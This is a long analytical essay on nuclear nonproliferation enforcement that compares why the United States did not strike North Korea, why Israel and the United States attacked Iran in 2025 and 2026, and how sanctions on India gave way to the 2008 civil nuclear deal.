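North Korea may already have had a bomb by 1994. The CIA told Congress in 2002 that it had believed since the early 1990s that North Korea had one or possibly two. But the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* notes that no official said so definitively during the 1990s. If Perry's planners believed it in 1994, they were preparing to attack a country that might have retaliated with a nuclear weapon. That would be a problem for the retaliation view if it counts only nuclear retaliation. Perhaps the planners doubted that North Korea could use an untested device. When Perry and Carter explain why the strike did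 not go ahead, they stress North Korea's army and artillery.

South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, took credit for stopping the attack. According to his memoir, which 38 North draws on, he summoned the American ambassador in June 1994 and pleaded with him to prevent it. He then told President Clinton that a war would kill countless people and wreck the economy, and that by allowing it he "would be committing a sin before history and the Korean people."

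Kim's story changed over the years. In 2003, according to Fox News' *Clinton and former South Korean president argued over attacking North*, he said that Clinton had told him by telephone that bombing was about to begin, and that he had refused to commit South Korean troops. He also said the Americans were moving eight warships into position. By 2009 he put the number at 35 and was certain the United States would have attacked if he had not objected, as Na (2009) reports in *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994*. In Perry's less dramatic account, he decided against the strike because he expected North Korea to retaliate against the South and start a wider war. Kim did oppose a strike, but he probably exaggerated how close Clinton was to ordering one.

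Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and outlined a deal with Kim Il Sung. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its Yongbyon plants, let inspectors watch them and stayed in the NPT. The United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and a gradual move towards normal relations.

The threat of force may have helped produce the deal. In a report on infonews.ca, Perry later said of the American promise to stop a North Korean bomb that "then we really meant it." Miller and Narang also think the threat mattered, but only in combination with Jimmy Carter's visit and the American offers.

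### From the freeze to the first test

For the eight years of the freeze, fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs stayed in storage. Washington delivered oil late, fell behind on building the reactors and kept most of its sanctions. North Korea began buying enrichment technology from A. Q. Khan's network. Miller and Narang blame both governments. They cite the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker's explanation that Washington saw the deal as a limit on weapons, while Pyongyang cared most about the promise of normal relations.

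North Korea was also extending the range at which it could retaliate. In August 1998 it fired a missile over Japan, a sign that it would soon be able to hit any part of the country. Clinton asked Perry and Ashton Carter to review American policy. In *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times in January 2003, they recalled that one argument they could offer Pyongyang was that it didn't need nuclear weapons, because its conventional firepower already made war "a distinctly unpleasant prospect" for the United States. They were in effect conceding that North Korea could deter an attack without a bomb.

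The second Bush administration stopped the talks and demanded tougher terms. In October 2002 it accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. Washington cut off the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and restarted Yongbyon.

Perry and Carter warned that month that North Korea could extract plutonium for about five bombs within weeks and then move it anywhere. A strike on Yongbyon would have destroyed the reactor but missed the plutonium, so p was falling before North Korea had tested anything. Miller and Narang think the Bush administration held back mainly because it feared North Korea had already separated enough plutonium for several bombs. North Korea's artillery was also still in place, and American forces were about to invade Iraq.

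At the end of 2004, the head of the IAEA estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for four to six bombs. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006. The explosion measured less than one kiloton, so the device probably did not work as intended, but a second test in 2009 produced two to eight kilotons. The Security Council responded with sanctions, which Russia and China weakened. North Korea promised in 2005, 2007 and 2012 to limit or give up its program in exchange for aid and other concessions, but none of the promises lasted.

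### The threats of 2017

Between 2010 and 2017 North Korea carried out four more nuclear tests and more than 80 missile tests. The nuclear test of September 2017 had a yield well above 100 kilotons, which suggests a hydrogen bomb or something close to one. North Korea also tested its first missiles able to reach the American mainland. American military intelligence thought the country might have as many as 60 nuclear weapons. An American president considering an attack now had to weigh the possible loss of American cities as well as Seoul.

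American officials nevertheless threatened North Korea more openly than they had for years. Trump said that the military was "locked and loaded," and his national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, talked about a "preventive war," according to Opinión Global's *How North Korea Won*. The new missiles gave Washington more to fear from attacking North Korea and more reason to want the program stopped, so r × L and B both rose. The United States did not attack, and Trump met Kim Jong Un the next year.

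Some of Trump's advisers still worried more about North Korea's artillery than about its nuclear weapons. In August 2017 his chief strategist, Steve Bannon, said there was no military solution until somebody could show him that ten million people in Seoul would not die in the first 30 minutes "from conventional weapons." Defense Secretary James Mattis, also citing the artillery, said a war in Korea would probably be "the worst kind of fighting in most people's lifetimes."

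In September 2022, North Korea's parliament passed a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the system that commands its nuclear forces. The law is meant to deter an enemy who might hope to kill Kim before he could order a launch. It also allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack on the leadership. Nobody outside North Korea can know whether its officers would carry out the automatic strike, but an attacker would have to take the possibility seriously.

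The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. This estimate is lower than the American figure from 2017 because the methods differ, not because North Korea has disarmed.

### What the artillery could do to Seoul

Bannon's figure was far too high. In *Lost Seoul*, Anderson and Press (2025) collected earlier estimates from the Pentagon, the Congressional Research Service, the RAND Corporation and the analyst Roger Cavazos, and built their own model of an artillery attack on the city.

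| Source of estimate | Attack | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2006 | Artillery barrage on Seoul | 250,000 casualties |
| Cavazos, 2012 | Artillery attack on Seoul | About 30,000 deaths |
| Congressional Research Service, 2017 | First few days of fighting | Up to 300,000 deaths |
| RAND, 2020 | One-hour barrage on Seoul | 6,620 to 10,680 deaths |
| Anderson and Press, 2025 | Attack during a crisis | About 2,600 deaths |

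The northern edge of Seoul is 30 kilometres from North Korean territory, but few of the North's 21,000 artillery pieces can reach the capital. Only a heavy gun called the Koksan and a large rocket launcher have the range, and North Korea has about 432 of each. Anderson and Press assume that 70% are near the border, two thirds of those are opposite Seoul, and 80% of those work. That leaves about 160 of each (432 × 0.7 × ⅔ × 0.8).

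A Koksan gun fires about two rounds every five minutes. Allied forces would already have many of its shelters on their target lists, and radar would trace shells back to launchers that had moved. Residents would be taking cover. Anderson and Press also found that shelling in past wars killed far fewer people per round than most estimates assume. In their model, even a surprise attack by skilled and motivated crews would kill about 4,600 people. If the United States and South Korea struck the guns first, between 700 and 1,100 would die.

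These figures cover only deaths in Seoul from conventional explosives, so they exclude the wounded, economic damage, towns closer to the border and any use of chemical weapons. They are also based on today's South Korean army, which is much better at destroying artillery than the army of 1994 was. Perry was therefore probably right to fear heavier losses than the model now predicts. Even an exaggerated estimate deters as well as an accurate one if decision-makers believe it.

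If Anderson and Press are right, nuclear weapons now account for more of North Korea's deterrent than Bannon thought. If a single nuclear strike on Seoul would kill 260,000 people, a 1% chance of such a strike would add as many expected deaths as the artillery attack in the model. The two dangers are linked, because a North Korean leader who saw the artillery being destroyed within hours might use nuclear weapons to stop the war.

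### Seoul's refusal and Israel's willingness

Pyung Hwa Park and Uri Kidron argued in a June 2026 38 North article comparing North Korea with Iran that the most important factor was whether a threatened neighbour would accept the consequences of war. In their view, Israel's willingness to do so stopped the programs of Iraq, Syria and Iran, but South Korea was unwilling. None of the three South Korean presidents who held office while the North still had no tested bomb (Kim Young-sam, Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun) treated force as an option. Kim Young-sam told an American diplomat in 2008 that he regretted having talked Clinton out of the strike.

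Park and Kidron overstate Israel's success, since the 1981 raid on Osirak was followed by a much larger Iraqi program, which ended only after Iraq lost a war. They also treat the decision to strike as the neighbour's, though in Korea it belonged to the United States. Seoul had great influence over that decision, since American forces would have fought from South Korean soil beside South Korean troops. Perry and Carter wrote in 2003 that no strategy could succeed without South Korea and Japan. But Perry had his own reasons for rejecting the strike and might have done so even if Kim Young-sam had approved.

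South Korea may also have had less to gain from a strike than Israel did. Its leaders believed that the North could destroy Seoul even without nuclear weapons, so preventing it from building them would have removed only part of the danger.

Miller and Narang reject Debs and Monteiro's earlier argument that North Korea got a bomb because its conventional weapons deterred attack. They point out that Iraq and Iran could also have hit American allies and bases, yet neither got a bomb. They add that the argument is nearly circular if the only evidence of deterrence is that no attack took place. The records of 1994 weaken that second objection, because Rhee's warning and Perry's reasoning show that officials worried about retaliation before the decision. The comparison with Iraq and Iran is harder to answer, though neither could do to an American ally what North Korea was thought able to do to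 Seoul in a few hours.

Their own explanation gives more weight to China. China did not want North Korea to have the bomb, but it feared that a collapse would send refugees over the border and might bring American troops to it. It opposed UN sanctions in 1993 and 1994, and its trade with North Korea grew dramatically between 2006 and 2014. Narang thinks Chinese protection also helped to prevent an American attack, but most of the evidence concerns sanctions. By Perry's and Carter's accounts, the United States decided against an attack in 1994 because of the danger to South Korea.

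Other writers blame American diplomacy for North Korea's success. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, written while the Agreed Framework was still in force, argues that punishing North Korea for past violations was more likely to cause proliferation than to prevent it. 38 North's *Bad History* (2017) points to October 2000, when Kim Jong Il offered to stop making medium- and longer-range missiles. Perry recalled that an agreement that also covered the nuclear program was three to six months from being signed. Clinton left the agreement to his successor, who refused to negotiate for nearly two years.

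Failed diplomacy helps explain why North Korea was still building a bomb in 2003, but not why the United States didn't bomb Yongbyon once talks had failed. The agreement of 2000 might not have held anyway, since North Korea was already buying enrichment equipment. Still, the only long halt in plutonium production came from a bargain. A longer freeze would have kept the option of force open, because the plutonium would have stayed in fuel rods that inspectors could see and aircraft could hit.

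The military option closed in stages. In 1994 the United States could have destroyed the program but feared that North Korea would retaliate against Seoul. By 2003 it could no longer count on finding the plutonium, and after 2017 it also had to fear retaliation against its own cities. The threat of conventional retaliation gave North Korea time to build a bomb, which then made its protection much harder to remove. This supports a broad version of the retaliation view. Unusually, America's alliance with South Korea also helped protect North Korea, because an attack would have put Seoul at risk.

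Comparisons with Iran since 2025 usually credit nuclear weapons with protecting North Korea from attack. Kelly (2025), in *My latest for Foreign Policy un-paywalled*, argues that Israel would probably have left Iran alone if it had crossed the nuclear threshold, and the MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* contrasts Pyongyang's steady progress with Tehran's decision to wait just short of a weapon. The Toda Peace Institute's *Tehran, Caracas, why not Pyongyang* gives three reasons the United States did not attack North Korea: Trump was more restrained about using force in his first term, North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and South Korea did not want war. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, adds that no country with Israel's influence in Washington wants the United States to attack North Korea.

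### Trump's answer

On 29 September 2026 a reporter asked Trump why North Korea could have nuclear weapons if Iran could not. Trump replied that there had been "another president" at the time, Jeong reports in *Trump: "Kim Jong Un Is My Friend"* (2026). He added that Kim was a friend and would be fine as long as Trump was in office. Hindustan Times' *‘Kim Jong Un a friend’* (2026) quotes him calling North Korea's arsenal "pretty large". According to Chan's *Why Can North Korea but Not Iran Have Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), he also said that earlier presidents had had a chance to stop it.

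The first part of this answer is close to the retaliation view. Trump said only that the time to prevent North Korea's weapons had passed, not that it had a right to them or that they were harmless. He left out his first term, when North Korea tested its most powerful bomb and the missiles that can reach the United States.

Trump's friendship with Kim is a weaker explanation. Trump was threatening Kim in 2017, when Kim already had the arsenal, so the friendship cannot be what first protected North Korea. The weapons may even have helped create the friendship, since the Toda Peace Institute's article suggests that they got Trump's attention. Washington accepted Israel's bomb in 1969 partly because it was too late to prevent it, but Israel was already a friend, whereas North Korea was still an enemy when it built its arsenal.

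Trump's acceptance is also personal, and does not change North Korea's status under the NPT, lift the UN sanctions or commit the next president. North Korea wants more than this. On the day Trump spoke, it again declared the question of its disarmament closed and its nuclear status irreversible, Makarychev (2026) reports in *Trump Called Kim Jong Un His Friend*. Its foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, has said it will keep the weapons whatever position the United States takes, according to Vesti.az (2026). Kim had still not responded to Trump's proposals for talks.

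## Iran: attacked short of a bomb in 2025 and 2026

Fear of what North Korea could do to Seoul helped keep the United States from bombing Yongbyon in 1994. Iran could also do serious damage without a nuclear weapon, but Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Iran is therefore the hardest recent test of the retaliation view.

### The 2015 deal and its collapse

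Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002. Over the next decade the United States and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, American and Israeli malware wrecked centrifuges, and Israel killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Under the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, stockpile no more than 300 kg and accept close inspection, in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. That November inspectors still found Iran within the limits and could visit every site they needed to, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA Reports*. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped honoring its commitment to tell the IAEA about new plants as soon as it decided to build them. Two months later, after an explosion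 at its Natanz enrichment plant that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60%.

By June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT had made. Bombs usually need uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the enrichment work comes at the start, when there is the most unwanted uranium to remove. By the standard formula, uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as roughly enough for one bomb. Iran's stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment.

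Iran would still have had to turn the uranium gas into metal and build a working device. Shortly before the strikes, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* warned that past weapons research and the growing enrichment program had put Iran in a better position to move quickly toward a bomb. It recommended a deal to reverse the most dangerous work and tighten inspections.

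### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board did so because Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, and because the agency could not verify that Iran had kept all its material out of weapons. The Board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day.

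Israel's attacks on nuclear facilities continued until 24 June. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, hitting sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

Israel could not have prepared a twelve-day campaign overnight, so the Board's finding was more useful to the attackers as a justification than as a reason, although Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, treats it as the apparent start of the escalation that led to the air strikes. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, did not endorse the attack, and on 13 June he reminded the Board that, under the agency's resolutions, armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter.

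### From the return of sanctions to a second war

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June for their safety. In July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency, but in September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for restarting inspections. UN sanctions returned on 28 September. On 20 November the Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement terminated.

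American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, and Grossi attended to advise on inspections. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, describes the negotiations as ongoing and mentions technical discussions planned in Vienna for the following week.

The United States and Israel attacked the next morning. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American partners across the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. A ceasefire began on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports.

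On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war and lift both blockades, but they soon disagreed about its terms on inspections. Grossi said that it required Iran to admit inspectors, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to let them in. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

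By December the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The US military had turned away at least 163 vessels under its renewed blockade and said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf. Trump argued the blockade was working so well that he did not need a deal or a return to full-scale war.

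### What the bombing destroyed and what it hid

| | Before the strikes of June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Three in operation | Destroyed or badly damaged |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June, not yet inspected | Location and condition unknown to the IAEA |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unverified |
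| Stock of centrifuges | Workshops closed to inspectors since 2021 | Unknown |
| Inspectors' access | Declared nuclear facilities | Bushehr power plant only |

Nearly all the damage to Iran's enrichment program dates from June 2025. In satellite images from the 2026 war, the IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, a November 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, counts none of this as a major strike on a nuclear site.

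The IAEA's assessment of Iran's nuclear program had barely changed after three months of war, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. This is only weak evidence that the war achieved nothing against the program, because the agency could not see most of it. But it means nobody can confirm any progress towards the war's stated nuclear aim.

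The missing uranium is the most serious loss. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium often enough to detect a diversion within a month, so its check was already overdue in July 2025. Grossi said in March 2026 that much of the stock was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from before the war showed regular traffic around a tunnel entrance there, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

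Iran has not declared the location of the Isfahan enrichment plant, which makes the problem worse. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels, though one senior diplomat said its location was unknown. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency said it did not know whether the plant held nuclear material. Since so little enrichment work remains, a plant far smaller than Natanz could complete it if the uranium is still usable and Iran has kept enough centrifuges.

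The 2025 strikes made large-scale enrichment harder, but nobody can say how much they delayed a first bomb without knowing what happened to the uranium enriched to 60%. The strikes also lowered the chance that another attack would work (p in the attack rule), since an attacker now has to find material that inspectors used to count. Inspectors in Iran lack the power that inspectors in Iraq had after 1991 to find and destroy what the bombing had missed.

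### Who is to blame for the lost inspections

Iran blamed the attackers in a letter to the IAEA of 2 February 2026, in which it said that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it told members of the IAEA's Board that there was no solid guarantee that the United States, which sits on the Board, would not use inspectors' findings to choose targets. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program.

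In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blamed the situation on the American and Israeli attacks. A year later he said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". They say that inspectors have long been ready to return and face no technical obstacle. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", Al-Monitor reports. He had written to Iran in February that its cooperation could not depend on the removal of threats.

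Grossi has the stronger legal case, since Iran remains in the NPT and its safeguards agreement is still in force. But Iran had good reason to fear another attack, as the war that began weeks after its letter showed. Iran had declared all eight nuclear facilities that the IAEA first listed as affected by the 2025 attacks, so declaring them had not protected them.

Iran's behaviour is consistent with either protecting the sites or hiding something. Before the 2026 war, it had let inspectors into every undamaged nuclear facility at least once, except an unfinished power plant that held no nuclear material. It refused them only at the bombed sites and the Isfahan plant, which are the most likely targets for new strikes and also the best places to hide enriched uranium. The IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran rather than on site. Iran did not provide the design,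 so danger to the inspectors cannot have been the main obstacle, although drawings could also help someone plan an attack.

### What retaliation cost, and why it did not deter

Iran limited its response to the American strikes of June 2025. It gave warning before firing at the base in Qatar, where nobody died. American officials may have expected similar restraint in 2026, but Iran had much less reason to hold back after an attack that killed its supreme leader and came with calls to overthrow his government.

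This time Iran hit targets in Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. It struck American missile-defence radars and forced a shutdown at Qatar's main gas complex. The closure of the strait caused record disruption to oil supplies and pushed up prices around the world. The Pentagon said it had spent $48.3 billion on the war by November. Trump's party lost control of Congress that month, and many commentators partly blamed the war.

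The conflict also endangered the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, a country that had broken no nuclear rules. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation, and the plant had to use diesel generators, Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2026).

The attackers expected retaliation. Israel projected casualties in 2025, and on the first day of the 2026 war Trump told Americans that there might be US casualties (Ward, 2026). The attackers may still have underestimated their losses. In the invented example from earlier, an enforcer expected to gain 60 units from a strike and to lose 20. If retaliation is certain rather than 20% likely, the expected loss rises to 60 and the strike only breaks even. If the damage is also greater than expected, the enforcer loses more than it gains, but it finds this out only after it has bombed the target.

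The threat of retaliation therefore protects a state only if the enforcer believes in advance that the damage would be unbearable. North Korea's artillery seems to have been enough in 1994, but Iran's missiles and its position on the Strait of Hormuz were not in 2025 or 2026. The phrase "unable to retaliate" does not fit states like Iran, which can retaliate but cannot threaten a loss that the enforcer refuses to accept.

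It also matters who would suffer, because an enforcer can discount losses that others bear unless they have enough influence to stop it, as South Korea may have had in 1994. Much of the damage in 2026 fell on Gulf states and fuel buyers, not on the United States.

American forces now spend much of their effort escorting ships through the strait. The United States has probably avoided major strikes on nuclear sites mainly because the remaining targets are buried or have not been found, which makes p low. Fear of further retaliation is probably a lesser reason, because the United States is already fighting Iran and suffering much of the harm that retaliation would cause.

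### How far the war was about nuclear weapons

The June 2025 campaign is the better test of nuclear enforcement. The United States attacked only enrichment plants and related nuclear facilities. Enrichment plants were also central targets for Israel, though it struck Iran's military too.

The 2026 war had much wider aims. Trump said Iran's leaders had "rejected every opportunity to renounce their nuclear ambitions", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says the U.S. has begun ‘major combat operations in Iran’* (2026). But he also said the strikes would destroy Iran's missiles and annihilate its navy. He accused Iran of planning missiles that could reach the United States and urged Iranians to take over their government, according to the Associated Press' *Trump urges Iranians to ‘take over your government’* (2026).

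Some of the nuclear arguments for the war were also hard to reconcile. Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" the program, and in February 2026 that Iran had restarted it. In April he said he did not care about the enriched uranium because it was underground. If he meant that, the material closest to a bomb was not his main target.

Each of the three views can therefore explain part of the war. The threat view fits the attackers' fear of Iran's missiles and hostility to Israel, although American military intelligence had judged that Iran would need until 2035 to build missiles able to reach the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a reason closer to the alliance view, that Israel was about to attack anyway and Iran would then have hit American bases. Trump denied that Israel had forced him to act. The retaliation view explains why an attack was possible, since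 Iran had no bomb, but not why it came in February 2026.

The attack also damaged the prospects for a negotiated limit. Araghchi said in December that Americans had "bombed the negotiating table" and that "there is no trust", according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). He added that diplomacy was still possible. Iran was in talks with Washington before both campaigns, so it now has reason to doubt that negotiating will protect it. Libya's fate gave other governments similar reason to doubt that disarming would protect them.

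### Whether Iran will now build a bomb

Those who expect Iran to build a bomb point out that the attacks gave it a stronger motive, ended most inspections, and may have left it with the uranium. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and his death may have weakened it. Iranian politicians now openly debate leaving the NPT and changing the country's nuclear doctrine. The head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, says Iranian experts can rebuild the damaged sites, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

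Rebuilding an enrichment plant does not prove that Iran has decided to make a weapon, however. Iran has long denied wanting one, and before the 2026 war the IAEA had found no evidence that it was making one. Many Western analysts describe its policy as hedging, or staying close enough to a bomb to gain influence without building it. On this reading, the uranium is more useful for trading for sanctions relief and safety from attack than for making a bomb. But hedging did not prevent the attacks of 2025 and 2026, which weakens the case for continuing it.

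The main argument against Iran rushing to build a bomb is that it could be caught. Israeli and American intelligence was good enough to find and kill Iran's leaders, and Trump said in December that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. If an enemy had a 10% chance each month of discovering the work and stopping it, Iran would have a 53% chance of finishing a bomb that took six months (0.9⁶), but only an 8% chance if it took two years (0.9²⁴).

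These percentages are illustrative, but they show why experts who agree about Iran's motives can disagree about what it will do. If Iran has a working enrichment plant near usable 60% uranium, it might complete a rush for a bomb before anyone could stop it. If the uranium is buried under rubble or most of the centrifuges are gone, a rush would expose Iran to attack for much longer. Inspectors could narrow the range by visiting Isfahan, but as of December 2026 Iran had not let them in.

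## India: from sanctions to the 2008 civil nuclear deal

Israel and the United States bombed Iran, an NPT member that had no nuclear weapon. India never joined the treaty and exploded nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, yet since 2008 it has been able to buy uranium and reactors abroad while keeping its arsenal. The United States first punished India, then led the effort to exempt it from the rules. India had nuclear weapons throughout this change in US policy, so the case helps distinguish the retaliation view from the other two.

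### The 1974 test and the suppliers' rules

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, on 18 May 1974, in CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada. The United States had supplied the heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking any promise. But the United States had told India in 1970 that it would not regard any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, as the American diplomat Schneider (1974) noted in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent on the day of the test. Canada's prime minister had given India a similar warning.

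President Nixon and Henry Kissinger paid little attention to India's nuclear program before its 1974 test. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), India's refusal to sign the NPT was not an issue for them, and intelligence reporting on the program declined in the 20 months before the test. The American embassy had advised in 1972 that outside pressure would not sway such a nationalist country. After the test, Canada stopped supplying reactor fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union, which wanted good relations with India, took over as supplier.

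The more lasting response was a set of export rules. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which makes decisions by consensus. Kissinger wanted to work with other suppliers rather than have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). France, then outside the NPT, made the group possible by joining but also kept its guidelines weak. The guidelines, published in 1978, required safeguards on exported items, but a buyer could still run uninspected plants of its own.

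Congress went further that year by making American nuclear trade depend on "full-scope" safeguards, meaning inspections of all of a country's nuclear material. This ended cooperation with India. The suppliers adopted a similar rule in 1992, which exempted the five recognized nuclear-weapon states but not India. India would have had to open its weapons plants to inspectors to buy a foreign power reactor.

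### What the 1998 sanctions cost

India conducted five more nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. Jaswant Singh defended the tests as a matter of equal security. Kittrie, drawing on George Perkovich's history of the program, attributes them mainly to domestic politics and the ambitions of ageing scientists. The tests triggered the Glenn Amendment for the first time, requiring President Clinton to stop most aid, arms sales, government export credit and American bank loans to the Indian government.

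The direct losses were small. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, put the lost American aid at $51.3 million, though the freeze on export credit affected about $500 million of pending American sales. Fourteen countries suspended aid programs, but only Japan's were large, including $1.2 billion in loans to India. The United States held less than 18% of the World Bank's votes and could not block loans alone, but the G-8 governments agreed to oppose new ones except for humanitarian purposes. They did not agree on other measures. Within days of the tests, Russia confirmed that it would go ahead with a $2.6 billion reactor contract, and France and Britain refused to impose sanctions of their own.

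Private investors reacted more strongly than aid agencies. From April to June 1998, India's net capital inflow was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or roughly 1% of annual output. Aid payments fell by only 5% over the financial year, because the sanctions blocked new commitments but not existing loans. When the sanctions began, India had enough foreign currency to pay for six months of imports. It then raised more than $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad, and by October its reserves were above their April level.

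The Asian financial crisis and India's own budget also worried investors, so the sanctions did not cause all of the fall in investment. Morrow and Carriere tried to isolate the effect of the sanctions by looking at stock prices around sanctions news. Indian shares fell almost 10% relative to other Asian markets after Washington announced the details of the sanctions in June, and rose about 12% relative to the international market after the Senate voted in July to exempt farm credits. But the Indian market did not recover when Clinton waived most of the sanctions in November. Morrow and Carriere therefore think economic policy did more damage, and describe the sanctions' effect on India as marginal but not negligible.

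The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a trade model to estimate that the American sanctions cost India $320 million and the United States $161 million. The Indian government's estimate for 1998 was higher, at about $1.5 billion, but this was still less than half a percent of India's output in a year when its economy grew by 5.6%.

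The sanctions were too mild and too brief to show whether longer ones would have changed Indian policy. The threat of sanctions may have achieved more. Kittrie thinks it contributed significantly to India's decision not to test again between 1974 and 1998.

### How Washington lifted them

The State Department announced in June 1998 that it wanted India and Pakistan to stop testing, sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop making material for bombs, refrain from deploying nuclear weapons, control their exports and reduce tensions with each other. Deputy Secretary of State Strobe Talbott pursued these aims in a long series of talks with Jaswant Singh.

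Congress began to relax the sanctions almost at once. In July it exempted agricultural export credits, which farmers wanted to keep. In October it let the president waive other sanctions for a year, and Clinton used this power in November to restore export credit and investment support. The United States still opposed most World Bank loans to India. Congress granted a broader waiver in 1999, and President George W. Bush lifted the remaining nuclear sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

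India kept to a voluntary moratorium on testing but never signed the test ban treaty or stopped making bomb material. Kittrie attributes the retreat to factors including lobbying by American companies, pressure from the Indian-American community, and other countries' reluctance to impose serious sanctions. In *Non-proliferation shortcuts don't pay*, Ahmed (2004) describes how American aims shrank over a longer period, from eliminating the Indian and Pakistani programs to reversing them and finally to freezing them. She considers even the freeze "mere rhetoric".

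### The terms of the deal

On 18 July 2005 Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would seek "full civil nuclear energy cooperation" with India. To do that, Bush had to change American law and persuade the Nuclear Suppliers Group to waive its 1992 rule.

India first had to separate its civilian plants from its military ones. In March 2006 it published a plan for doing this, which Kerr (2012) describes in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a report for Congress.

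| Part of the program | Open to inspectors | Closed to inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 14 of 22 (six already under safeguards, eight more by 2014) | Eight |
| Fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they use | None | A test reactor and a prototype |
| Uranium enrichment | None | All plants |
| Reprocessing | Existing safeguards on one plant | Other plants |
| Plutonium-producing research reactors | None | CIRUS, until it closed in 2010, and Dhruva |
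| Future power reactors | Those India chooses to call civilian | Any others |

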